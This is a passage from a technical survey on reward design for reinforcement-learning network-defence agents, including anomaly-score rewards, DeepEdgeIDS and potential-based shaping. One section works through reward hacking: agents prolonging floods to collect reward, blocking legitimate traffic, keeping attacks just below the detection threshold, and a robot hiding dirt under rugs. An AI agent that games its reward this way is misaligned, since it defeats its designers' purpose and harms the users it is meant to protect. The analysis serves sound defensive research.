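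The designer then needs a threshold above which a score counts as abnormal. In *RL and Fingerprinting to Select Moving Target Defense Mechanisms for Zero-day Attacks*, Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022) protected a radio sensor running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They recorded 46 measures of its internal activity over eight days without attacks, and trained an autoencoder that compressed the 46 values to 7. Their threshold was the average error on held-out normal data plus 2.5 standard deviations. About 0.6% of clean samples would exceed this threshold if the errors followed a normal distribution, but 5% did in their tests.

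The method can also fail in the other direction. In the two-measurement example, a record of (100, 100) scores 0, although it represents fifty times the traffic of (2, 2). Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such a network keeps a few directions in the data, the columns of a matrix *V*, and rebuilds a record *x* as *xVVᵀ*. Take any record of the form *a = cVᵀ*. Because *VᵀV* is the identity matrix,

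$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The reconstruction is perfect however large *c* is, so some records arbitrarily far from all the training data score exactly 0. Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in non-linear networks, which also reconstructed records in the empty space between two groups of normal ones. An attack that increases every measurement in its usual proportion might therefore go unnoticed. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), the conditions under which autoencoders are reliable are still poorly understood.

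### Observation, trigger and reward

A designer can include the anomaly score in the agent's observation, use it to decide when the agent acts, or use it to compute the reward. A detector error has different consequences in each case.

When the score is part of the observation, it is one input among many. If it is often wrong on a certain machine but the reward is accurate, training can teach the agent to give it little weight there. When the score is a trigger, the agent runs only if the score crosses a threshold. An attack that stays below the threshold gets no response and leaves no record in the replay buffer, so the agent can't learn from the miss. When the score is part of the reward, a wrong score changes what the agent learns. If the detector labels an infected machine as clean, the agent receives a good reward for a response that failed.

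Huertas Celdrán and colleagues used their autoencoder as both trigger and reward. DeepEdgeIDS, discussed below, uses its score in all three places. Neither agent can choose to do nothing when the detector raises an alarm. Each must pick one of four responses, so the DQN only selects the response after the threshold has triggered one.

### Rewards from labelled data

The simplest reward uses labels instead of an anomaly score. Researchers take a dataset in which every record is labelled, for example as "normal" or "password guessing", and give the agent +1 for naming the right class and −1 for a mistake. Cyber gyms can also provide labels. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a controller for CAGE 2 looks at the last four observations and guesses whether the attacker is B-line, Meander or absent. It receives +1 if it is right and −1 if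 it is wrong, and needs to guess only once per episode.

Researchers artificially arrange the records in an intrusion dataset into a sequence. In the usual scheme, set out in *Analysis of Anomalous Behavior in Network Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each record is a state, each class is an action, and the next state is whatever record comes next in the batch. The agent's action has no effect on the next record, which removes the reason for using reinforcement learning. In the Bellman equation, an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. That second term normally varies with the action, but here it is the same for every action. If the agent can classify every record correctly, the second term is γ/(1 − γ), and the Q-values are as follows.

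| Discount factor | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | −0.999 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The best answer is the same in every row. With a discount factor of 0, the DQN learns to predict the immediate reward for each class, which is an indirect way of doing ordinary classification. A higher discount factor adds a large constant to every predicted value, and the network must learn that constant from its own changing estimates, while the difference between the values of the right and wrong answers stays at 2.

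Designers often multiply the reward by a severity weight, so that a mistake on a dangerous attack costs more. This changes the answer only when the agent is unsure. If attacks have weight *w* and normal records have weight 1, and the agent puts the probability of an attack at *p*, then answering "attack" is better when *pw* > 1 − *p*, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

The weight is another way of setting an alarm threshold. With a weight of 1, the agent raises an alarm only when its estimated probability of an attack is above 50%. A weight of 9 lowers that threshold to 10%.

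An early and much-cited example is *Deep Q-Learning based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Network Intrusion Detection* by Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and Alavizadeh (2021). They trained a DQN on NSL-KDD, a labelled collection of network connections with 41 measurements each. They note that the agent performs "no real action" on its environment. After 200 episodes, the agent classified 78.1% of test records correctly with a discount factor of 0.001, 74.7% with 0.1 and 75.8% with 0.9. They concluded that a low discount factor works best.

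The Q-values above suggest that this is because the task has no future consequences for the discount factor to weigh. The middle value did worst, so chance probably explains some of the differences. Reinforcement learning also did not improve accuracy. In Alavizadeh and colleagues' own comparison, an ordinary supervised network reached 83%, although it took 72 minutes to train and the DQN took 21.

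The accuracy scores for individual classes can also be misleading. One class covers attacks in which an outsider without an account gains access to a machine. With the discount factor at 0.9, the DQN identified none of the 2,754 such attacks in the test data and labelled 1,901 of them normal. Alavizadeh and colleagues report 88.5% accuracy on this class for their best model, but acknowledge that its results there were very low. Accuracy can be high despite poor detection because it also counts the records that the model correctly excludes from the class. A model that never predicted this class would score about 87.7%.

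Luna, Niure Kandel and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection*, which they first presented at a conference in 2025, report 99.68% accuracy with a duelling network on 2.18 million records from a newer dataset, CIC-IDS2018. Their reward for a correct answer is

$$r = S \times C + \min(0.5\log(\text{streak}),\ 2)$$

where *S* is the severity weight and *C* runs from 0.5 to 1 as the agent's confidence rises. The streak is the number of correct answers in a row. A wrong answer gives −*S* × *C* and ends the streak. Strictly speaking, the bonus makes later rewards depend on the current answer. But it too rewards only correct answers, so the task is still classification, even if the value of a long streak can outweigh the severity of a particular mistake.

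Luna and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which should make learning harder. Their duelling design probably helped, because its separate estimate of the situation's value can absorb the large constant.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because normal traffic makes up 88.9% of the records, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 88.9%. Luna and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a random forest, a standard classifier, reached 99% on the same dataset. They left web attacks out of their analysis because there were only 173 samples, but their results table shows zero precision and recall on that class. Missing all 173 changes the overall accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, although an attack on a web server may be how a serious intrusion starts. They also acknowledge that they trained and tested the model in the same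 environment, so the result doesn't measure how well it detects attacks whose technique was absent from training.

### Paying the agent for a return to normal

A label-free reward uses only signals available in operation. Huertas Celdrán and colleagues built a very simple one. When the autoencoder flags the Raspberry Pi, a DQN picks one of four responses: changing the device's network address, cleaning its shared software libraries, creating dummy files to trap ransomware, or disguising the file types. Two minutes later, the autoencoder checks the device again. If the new score is normal, the agent receives +1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, it receives −1 and tries again.

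Here the action does change what happens next, so the agent faces a genuine decision problem, though a short one, and the discount factor was only 0.1. The agent settled after about 7,000 episodes. With each response taking at least two minutes, training on a single live device would require nearly ten days of continuous infection.

Huertas Celdrán and colleagues tested six malware samples. They call the attacks zero-day because the agent started with no knowledge of them, but all six appeared in training. The table compares how often the autoencoder flagged each infection with how often the trained agent chose the right response.

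| Malware | Infected samples flagged (%) | Right response chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Bdvl (rootkit) | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| Data-leaking backdoor | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Jakoritar (backdoor) | 6.8 | 77.1 |
| The Tick (remote control) | 6.5 | 63.9 |
| Beurk (rootkit) | 5.1 | 15.3 |

Beurk is a rootkit, a type of malware that hides an intruder's presence. It was installed but did nothing harmful during the tests, and the autoencoder flagged the infected device about as often as a clean one. When the researchers gave the agent perfect rewards for Beurk, its accuracy rose from 15% to 67%, so most of the failure came from the reward. The rest probably came from the observation, since even a correctly rewarded agent struggles to recognise malware that barely changes the device's behaviour.

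After a wrong response to The Tick, the autoencoder still passed the device as normal about 94% of the time, compared with 88% after the right one. Wrong responses therefore earned a higher average reward, about 0.88 against 0.76, yet the agent chose correctly in 64% of cases. One likely reason is that the agent uses the same network weights for all observations. The data-leaking backdoor needs the same response as The Tick, a change of address, and the autoencoder judged it almost perfectly, so what the agent learned from that backdoor may have carried over. If so, an agent can learn the right response despite some bad rewards when similar attacks produce good ones, but it has no such help with an attack unlike any the detector catches.

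*CyberForce* (2023) extended this kind of reward to ten physical devices whose agents share what they learn. These agents found the right response to each attack faster than earlier agents trained centrally.

The score can also enter a reward with the opposite sign, because the designer decides whether unusual behaviour is good or bad for the agent's purpose. Möller (2025), in *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning*, designed a duelling DQN that decides when to move a visitor from a simple decoy to an elaborate one. Its purpose is to study attackers, so unusual behaviour is valuable. The prototype's reward does not yet use the anomaly score. It grows with the number of log entries the visitor generates, up to a cap. Möller plans to add a term for the autoencoder's score, partly because an unskilled attacker can inflate a log count.

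### The reward in DeepEdgeIDS

*Green Deep Reinforcement Learning for IoT Edge Intrusion Detection* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller reward that doesn't need labels. Its system, DeepEdgeIDS, protects the gateways that connect small devices such as sensors to a wider network. It defends against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

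An autoencoder scores the incoming traffic. If the score *A* exceeds a threshold τ, a DQN receives the packet rate, counts of two kinds of packet that open and acknowledge connections, the score itself, and the autoencoder's compressed version of the traffic. It then limits the packet rate, restricts requests to open connections, drops anomalous packets, or blacklists the sending addresses. The reward is

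$$R = \alpha A^{conf} + \mu S^{stab} - \lambda L - \delta E - \epsilon M - \zeta C - \rho B$$

The Greek letters are weights that the designer chooses. The other symbols stand for one benefit or cost each.

**Anomaly confidence** (*A^conf*) measures how far the score exceeds the threshold, as a fraction of the threshold, then maps the result to a fixed range. With a threshold of 0.02 and a score of 0.05, the excess is 1.5 times the threshold, which the commonly used logistic function maps to 0.82. The score comes from traffic that arrived before the response, so this term adds the same amount to the immediate reward whichever response the agent chooses. It can affect the choice only through rewards at later steps, where it may favour responses that leave anomalies in place.

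**Stabilisation** (*S^stab*) is the proportional fall in the packet rate after the response:

$$S^{stab}_t = \frac{\max(0,\ P_t - P_{t+1})}{P_t + \varepsilon}$$

Here *P* is the packet rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A fall from 10,000 packets a second to 2,000 gives 0.8, and a rise gives 0. Of the two positive terms, only this one directly measures an effect of the response, though it doesn't distinguish attack packets from legitimate ones.

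The reward has four terms for **overhead**: the delay before the response (*L*), the energy it uses (*E*), the share of memory in use (*M*) and the estimated carbon emissions (*C*). Jamshidi and colleagues calculate emissions by multiplying energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity supply, so the reward in effect penalises energy use twice.

**Blocking cost** (*B*) penalises aggressive responses. It is the main protection for legitimate users, because without it the agent could raise its reward by blocking as much traffic as possible.

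How well that protection works depends on the weights, and Jamshidi and colleagues don't publish their values. If ρ is small compared with μ, the agent will blacklist freely. The formula also has no penalty for missed attacks. Traffic below the threshold τ produces no action and no reward, so the designer sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms by choosing τ before training the DQN.

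Jamshidi and colleagues compared DeepEdgeIDS with AutoDRL-IDS, a second DQN system whose reward uses the true detection and false-alarm rates from labelled data. They evaluated both on Bot-IoT, a labelled dataset of device traffic, and on a physical test bed, where an attacking computer flooded Raspberry Pi 4 gateways while two software tools generated legitimate traffic.

| | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
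|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEdgeIDS, label-free | 98.0 | 92.4 | 97.6 |
| AutoDRL-IDS, labelled | 94.0 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. In live tests, DeepEdgeIDS reached 97.0% accuracy and stabilised the gateway within 0.65 seconds of a severe attack. It used about 35% of the gateway's processing capacity, compared with 25% for AutoDRL-IDS. Several existing detectors in the same comparison were more accurate, including one at 99.3%.

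These figures mostly measure the detector. The DQN acts only after the autoencoder has raised an alarm, and accuracy, precision and recall don't depend on whether it then slows the traffic or blacklists the sender. The study didn't compare the DQN with a fixed response, such as always limiting the packet rate, so it doesn't show that the DQN adds anything.

The evidence on new attacks is also limited. Jamshidi and colleagues created unseen floods by varying packet sizes, randomising the gaps between packets, switching protocols, rotating source addresses and mixing two kinds of flood. The timing and traffic patterns were new, but the basic technique was still flooding. The researchers say that DeepEdgeIDS adapted better than AutoDRL-IDS, but they give no separate score for the unseen floods, so readers can't tell how much performance DeepEdgeIDS lost on them.

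### When it pays to block every alarm

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the 92.4% reported for DeepEdgeIDS does not by itself show that automatic blocking would be safe. The reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 19% of the test traffic was malicious and that about 1.9% of normal traffic raised a false alarm. Few organisations see close to 19% malicious traffic except during a flood.

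Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, where a flow is the traffic of one connection, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A detector with 97.6% recall catches 976 of those. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, which is lower than the rate implied for DeepEdgeIDS, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 normal flows. Only 976 of the 10,966 alarms, or 8.9%, are genuine.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this point with a harder case, a site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

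Axelsson's main worry was that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. An automated defender has the opposite problem, because it goes on responding to all of them, so the cost falls on the users it cuts off. Whether that cost is acceptable depends on what a missed attack would have cost. Let *m* be the harm from an attack that nobody blocks and *b* the harm from blocking a legitimate flow. Compared with doing nothing, blocking every alarm prevents 976*m* of harm and causes 9,990*b*. It pays when

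$$976\,m > 9{,}990\,b, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{m}{b} > \frac{9{,}990}{976} \approx 10.2$$

If π is the malicious share of the traffic, *F* the false-alarm rate and *D* the detection rate, the general condition is

$$\frac{m}{b} > \frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi D}$$

An agent that is 8.9% sure of an attack should block when the severity weight on attacks exceeds 10.2. This break-even ratio varies greatly with the conditions.

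| Malicious share | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (DeepEdgeIDS tests) | 1.9% | 92.4% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.9% | 10.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 19.5 |
| 1 in 50,000 (Axelsson's site) | 1% | 0.2% | 512 |

A reward tuned on the test traffic in the first row would encourage far too much blocking in the other rows. A ratio of 10 is easy to justify when blocking makes one visitor reload a web page, but much harder when it isolates a domain controller, because that may do nearly as much harm as the attack. A single blocking penalty for all machines is therefore unlikely to suit any of them well.

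Designers can respond by moving the threshold. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, choose a detector's operating point by its expected cost, which combines its error rates with the costs of each kind of error. Designers can also use "waiting-time policies", which *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring the signals. Acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

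Waiting for a second alarm can help a lot. In the million-flow example, an attack is 8.9% likely after one alarm and about 90% likely after a second from the same source, if the detector's errors are independent. They seldom are, because an unusual but legitimate backup job will look unusual both times, so the true figure would be lower. A DQN could learn how useful a second alarm is if its designer includes waiting among its actions. It would also have to learn how much harm the delay can do, since the whole intrusion at the school in the PaperCut attack took seven minutes.

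## What unintended behaviour can an anomaly-based reward encourage?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. It can happen without a malfunction or any intent. If bad defence raises the reward as much as good defence does, training may produce either.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a very small demonstration in which a DQN controls a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. It used rugs and delivered no dirt to the bin.

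An anomaly detector plays the same role as the sensor, because it measures how the network looks. The reward in DeepEdgeIDS, which protects device gateways from floods of traffic, allows several kinds of reward hacking. These follow from the published formula, and Jamshidi and colleagues don't report that the system exploited any of them.

### Keeping a flood going

DeepEdgeIDS rewards its agent at every step of an alarm for anomaly confidence, which rises with the anomaly score. This reward stops when the alarm does, so the agent receives it again at the next step if its response lets the flood continue.

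Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the confidence term is 0.8 during a flood, all the weights are 1 and nothing has a cost. The agent could blacklist the senders, which cuts traffic by 90% and ends the flood at once. That gives 0.8 for confidence and 0.9 for the fall in traffic, a return of 1.7. Or it could trim the traffic by a tenth at each of five steps, after which the flood ends. Each step then gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the return is

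$$0.9\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) \approx 3.69$$

The slow response earns more than twice as much as ending the flood at once, although it leaves the gateway under attack for five steps instead of one. Even two steps of trimming would earn slightly more, at 1.71.

The example simplifies by keeping confidence at 0.8 while traffic falls, but the incentive might remain even if confidence fell too. If the designer computes confidence with the logistic function, it is 0.5 at the alarm threshold. An agent that held a flood just above the threshold forever would still earn a return of about 5.

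In practice, the reward's penalties for delay, energy, memory and emissions could prevent this. If they add up to more than about 0.64 per step for either response, ending the flood at once becomes the better choice. A discount factor below about 0.48 has the same effect, although an agent that discounts so heavily will also neglect attacks that build up slowly. DeepEdgeIDS also has a fixed rule, outside the DQN, that blacklists any address whose traffic is anomalous for more than a set share of the time. The rule would eventually stop a flood from fixed addresses, but an attacker who keeps changing addresses might avoid it.

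### Blocking a legitimate surge

The reward for falling traffic depends only on the packet rate before and after the response, so an agent can earn it by blocking legitimate devices. Suppose a factory's power returns after a cut, and all its sensors reconnect at once and send their stored readings. Traffic rises from 1,000 packets a second to 10,000, and the autoencoder, which has never seen such a surge, raises an alarm. If the agent blacklists the sensors, traffic falls back to 1,000 and the agent earns 0.9, the same reward as for stopping a flooding attack of that size.

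The agent might be able to tell the two cases apart, because its observation includes counts of the packets that open and acknowledge connections. Real sensors complete their connections, while the senders in some floods do not. But the reward gives the agent no reason to treat the two cases differently.

The formula also rewards falls in traffic without penalising rises, so traffic that repeatedly falls and rises produces a reward on every fall. If a rate limit lapsed whenever the agent switched to another response, the agent could cut traffic by 80%, let it return and cut it again. One cut every two steps would give a return of 0.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.2, compared with 0.8 for a single lasting cut. An attacker who sends a flood in pulses would produce similar rewards even if the agent's responses had no effect.

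This kind of mistake goes back to at least 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus with the same one-sided form using PPO. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava, and could see only nearby cells. The bonus rewarded every move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Stepping back and forth between two cells forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test episodes ended up in loops. Without any bonus, 19 of 20 learned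 it. Although the task was simple navigation, the flaw is in the formula and doesn't depend on the setting.

### Missed attacks

DeepEdgeIDS learns only during alarms, and all 50,000 steps in its replay buffer come from them. The agent therefore receives no penalty for missing an attack, and further training of the DQN won't correct this.

The agent can't change the threshold, but its responses can change the detector's input. If the reward weights make the total reward positive at each step during an alarm, the agent gains from prolonging the alarm. If they make it negative, the agent gains from ending the alarm by any means, and slowing an attack until it falls just below the threshold works as well as stopping it. The slowed attack can then continue indefinitely without affecting the reward.

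Because deep Q-learning is off-policy, a designer could partly correct this later. When analysts discover a missed attack, they could add the relevant steps to the replay buffer with the penalty that inaction deserved. The agent would first need an action for waiting, which DeepEdgeIDS lacks.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer can remove the incentive to prolong a flood by rewarding reductions in the score instead of the score itself. The new term is the current score minus the discounted next score. It gives 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.08 during each of the first four steps of trimming, and 0.8 at the fifth, when the flood ends and the score drops to zero. The table uses the same two responses as before, and the score columns refer to the confidence value of 0.8.

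| Reward and response | From the score | From falling traffic | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, end at once | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Original, trim for five steps | 3.28 | 0.41 | 3.69 |
| Revised, end at once | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Revised, trim for five steps | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.21 |

The revised reward reverses the ranking. The deduction at each step cancels the amount added at the next, so only the starting score remains, however long the flood lasts.

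This is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential is the negative of the anomaly score, so a less anomalous network has a higher potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding a potential-based term to the reward never changes which policies are best, whatever the potential. They also proved that no other kind of term guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

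The proof takes only a few lines, as Klassen (2016) shows in lecture slides on the paper. Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract γΦ(*s′*) on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with *Q\** − Φ in place of *Q\**. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action does not change. For the same reason, a slightly suboptimal policy is suboptimal by the same amount under both rewards.

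The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the reward without the shaping term. In the table, the revised score term contributes 0.80 to both responses, so the choice between them depends entirely on falling traffic. Shaping has removed a bad incentive, but the agent still needs a good one. Shaping may help the agent learn faster, but it can't fix a flawed reward. Osei's robot also had potential-based shaping, to help it find the dirt and the bin, but it still used the rugs because shaping preserved the best policy for the sensor's reward.

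### Meeting the conditions on a real network

The potential must normally depend only on the state. If it also depends on the action, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that designers must remove it from the learned Q-values to keep the guarantee. The potential should also be bounded, and it must be zero wherever an episode truly ends.

Ng, Harada and Russell assumed that the agent sees the full state, which a network defender never does. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that shaping also preserves the ranking of policies based on only part of the state, because the shaping rewards cancel along every possible sequence of events. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that use the history of states, which would suit an anomaly score calculated from several minutes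 of traffic.

The cancellation requires the agent to receive the shaping term at every step, but DeepEdgeIDS learns only during alarms. If a flood stopped and then restarted, the agent would receive 0.8 when it stopped but would miss the matching penalty of 0.72, which applies at the quiet step just before the restart. An intermittent flood would therefore again give the agent a net reward. To use potential-based shaping properly, the designer would have to record quiet steps too.

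The end of an episode causes another difficulty, because simulated defence usually stops at an arbitrary step. After *T* steps, the shaping terms add up to γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s₀*), and the first part depends on the agent's actions. Over 100 steps, that part is negligible with a discount factor of 0.9, but with 0.99 the final potential keeps 37% of its weight, so an agent could gain a little reward by making the network look quiet just before the end.

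Setting the potential to zero at the end solves this, but because the potentials here are negative, the final step also cancels any remaining penalty, whether the episode ended in success or failure. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, 22.5% of early training episodes ended in the lava without shaping, compared with 53.3% when the potential was based on straight-line distance. The best policy had not changed, but the PPO agents received an immediate bonus for stepping into the lava and took time to learn that it wasn't worthwhile. A simulated defender would receive a similar bonus for losing if its episodes ended when the attacker won.

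Designers also retrain anomaly detectors as normal traffic changes, which changes the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee survives such changes. The form matters, however. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

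where *k* numbers the versions of the potential. If the detector changes between two steps, the designer must score the earlier state with the old version and the later state with the new one. A replay buffer complicates this, because it mixes rewards calculated with many versions of the detector.

Even when a designer meets all these conditions, the agent may not learn. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced their agent's view to five by five cells, three of the ten PPO agents with a potential based on the true shortest path never learned the wall task, while all ten agents without shaping learned it. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, but one explanation they suggest is that the potential depended on the agent's position in the whole grid, which the agent couldn't see. An anomaly score may cause less trouble if the agent's observation includes it, as in DeepEdgeIDS.

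The hardest part is finding a sound reward to add the shaping to. In a simulator, the designer can penalise every compromised machine, but on a real network nobody knows which machines are compromised. If an intruder leaves the anomaly score unchanged, the shaping potential is the same as on a clean network, and the reward gives the agent no incentive to act.

### What a blocking penalty can fix

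Designers who worry about excessive blocking usually add a penalty for it, as Jamshidi and colleagues did. Such a penalty is meant to change which policy is best, and it isn't potential-based because it depends on the action.

A penalty that grows with the severity of the response discourages drastic responses. Suppose a rate limit halves the traffic with a penalty of 0.1, while blacklisting cuts it by 90% with a larger penalty. An agent that considers only the current step prefers the rate limit once blacklisting's penalty exceeds 0.5. The factory's sensors would then keep half their capacity, but the agent would also choose the rate limit during a real flood of the same size, when blacklisting would be the right response. Because the penalty doesn't depend on who is affected, it can't make the agent treat sensors more leniently than attackers.

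A penalty for blocking can also strengthen the incentive to keep a flood going. If the penalty is 0.5 for blacklisting and 0.05 for each step of trimming, the original reward gives 1.20 for ending the flood at once and 3.48 for trimming, a gap of 2.28 compared with 1.99 without the penalties. With the revised score term, ending the flood at once still gives a higher reward than trimming, 1.20 compared with 1.00, but this reverses if the blacklisting penalty is raised above about 0.70. A blocking penalty also doesn't help with missed attacks, since it applies only when the agent responds.

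Osei's robot behaved better after retraining with a better-aimed penalty. Osei subtracted 2 points when it covered dirt, or was still carrying dirt when the episode ended, and retrained it for 800 episodes. The robot stopped using the rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. Its sensor score was still 23, so the score did not reflect the improvement. The penalty was only part of the remedy, because demonstrations of proper cleaning also made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and the robot's performance slipped back towards that of the unpenalised robot.

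That penalty worked partly because Osei could account for every piece of dirt. Any improvement in the sensor's reading came from dirt that the robot had delivered, covered or failed to deliver, and the penalty applied to the last two. A fall in traffic has a similar breakdown:

*fall in traffic = attack traffic removed + legitimate traffic removed + traffic that would have stopped anyway*

A penalty for removing legitimate traffic would target the right behaviour, but designers would need to know which traffic is legitimate. They can use partial substitutes, such as the number of logged-in users or registered sensors that a response cuts off. In a simulator that includes users, they can measure the harm directly. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend a network by badly disrupting its normal traffic.

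### Evidence from cyber-defence agents

There are few documented cases of reward hacking by cyber-defence agents. There seems to be no published case of a defender prolonging an attack to collect an anomaly reward, or learning to hide an attack from its own detector. In their workshop guidance, Hicks and colleagues define reward hacking and tell designers to guard against it, but give no example of an agent doing it.

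*CybORG++* (2024), a repaired version of the CAGE 2 simulator, lists faults in the original that probably influenced what defenders learned. Only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for losing a machine, so an agent could have improved its score by steering the attacker towards the other kinds. Bates and colleagues also identify several biases in the reward. The designers of CAGE 2 had foreseen at least one loophole. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, they gave the attacker a foothold that the defender can't restore, to rule out trivial strategies. Otherwise a defender could presumably win by restoring that machine repeatedly.

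The closest documented case is the Raspberry Pi that Huertas Celdrán and colleagues infected with the rootkit Beurk, where the DQN's reward depended on whether an autoencoder classified the device as normal after each response. It did so 92.9% of the time after the right response, and between 93.4% and 94.3% of the time after the three wrong ones, which left the rootkit in place. The wrong responses earned slightly more on average, about 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.86, and the trained agent chose the right one less often than it would have by picking at random. The reward was uninformative rather than hacked, because the autoencoder would usually have classified the device as normal whatever the agent did, and the agent hadn't found a way to fool it.

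The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that reward hacking is rare in this field. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many involving agents that exploited a reward or escaped a constraint. They observe that such stories mostly circulate as anecdotes rather than formal reports. Researchers also often judge a cyber defender by its average reward, which can't reveal reward hacking because a successful hack raises the average. In CAGE 2, the reward was also the competition score, so a defender that had found a loophole would have looked like a better defender.

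## Is it better to reward every step or only the outcome?

Each penalty a designer adds to close a loophole makes the reward denser. A dense reward, like those in DeepEdgeIDS and CAGE 2, scores many states and actions at every step. A sparse reward gives a score only in a few goal states, for example when no machine on the network is compromised. A sparse reward has fewer terms for an agent to exploit, but an agent that seldom receives any reward may learn nothing.

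*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines a reward's density as the share of possible moves between states whose reward is higher than usual. The definition sets no cut-off between sparse and dense, so "sparse" is a relative label. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks called the CAGE 2 reward sparse in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), but three years later the same researchers used it as an example of a dense reward.

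### Faster learning or fewer trade-offs

The main argument for rewarding every step is that the agent learns faster. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly when it was rewarded only for reaching the target than when it was also rewarded for every turn in the right direction, but it performed equally well by the end of training.

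Sometimes the agent never catches up. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over 1,000 training steps, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. On a harder puzzle, FlowFree, its success rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%, because the model almost never earned a reward to learn from.

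Dense rewards can also penalize disruption. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, gives the example of a defender that locks every account on the network because its reward is misaligned. A defender rewarded only for keeping attackers out could easily learn to do this.

The case for sparse rewards is that designers seldom know how large the reward or penalty for each step should be. Yawning Titan's standard reward deducts 1 point for restoring a node and 10 for isolating one, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the sizes. A designer who picks such numbers also decides, usually without meaning to, how many restorations count as much as one isolation. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, cites research in which agents learned faster with dense rewards but often reached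 higher success rates with sparse ones. Its own method trains a "teacher" model on a dense reward, then a "student" that learns from the teacher's model of the world but is rewarded only for the outcome.

Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for cyber defence, provided that the agent can feasibly reach the states that give a reward. If rewards are too rare at first, they suggest starting on small networks and moving to larger ones. Hicks and Bates also worked on the evidence below, so it isn't independent of this advice.

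### The prices in the CAGE 2 reward

Kiely and colleagues give the CAGE 2 reward as

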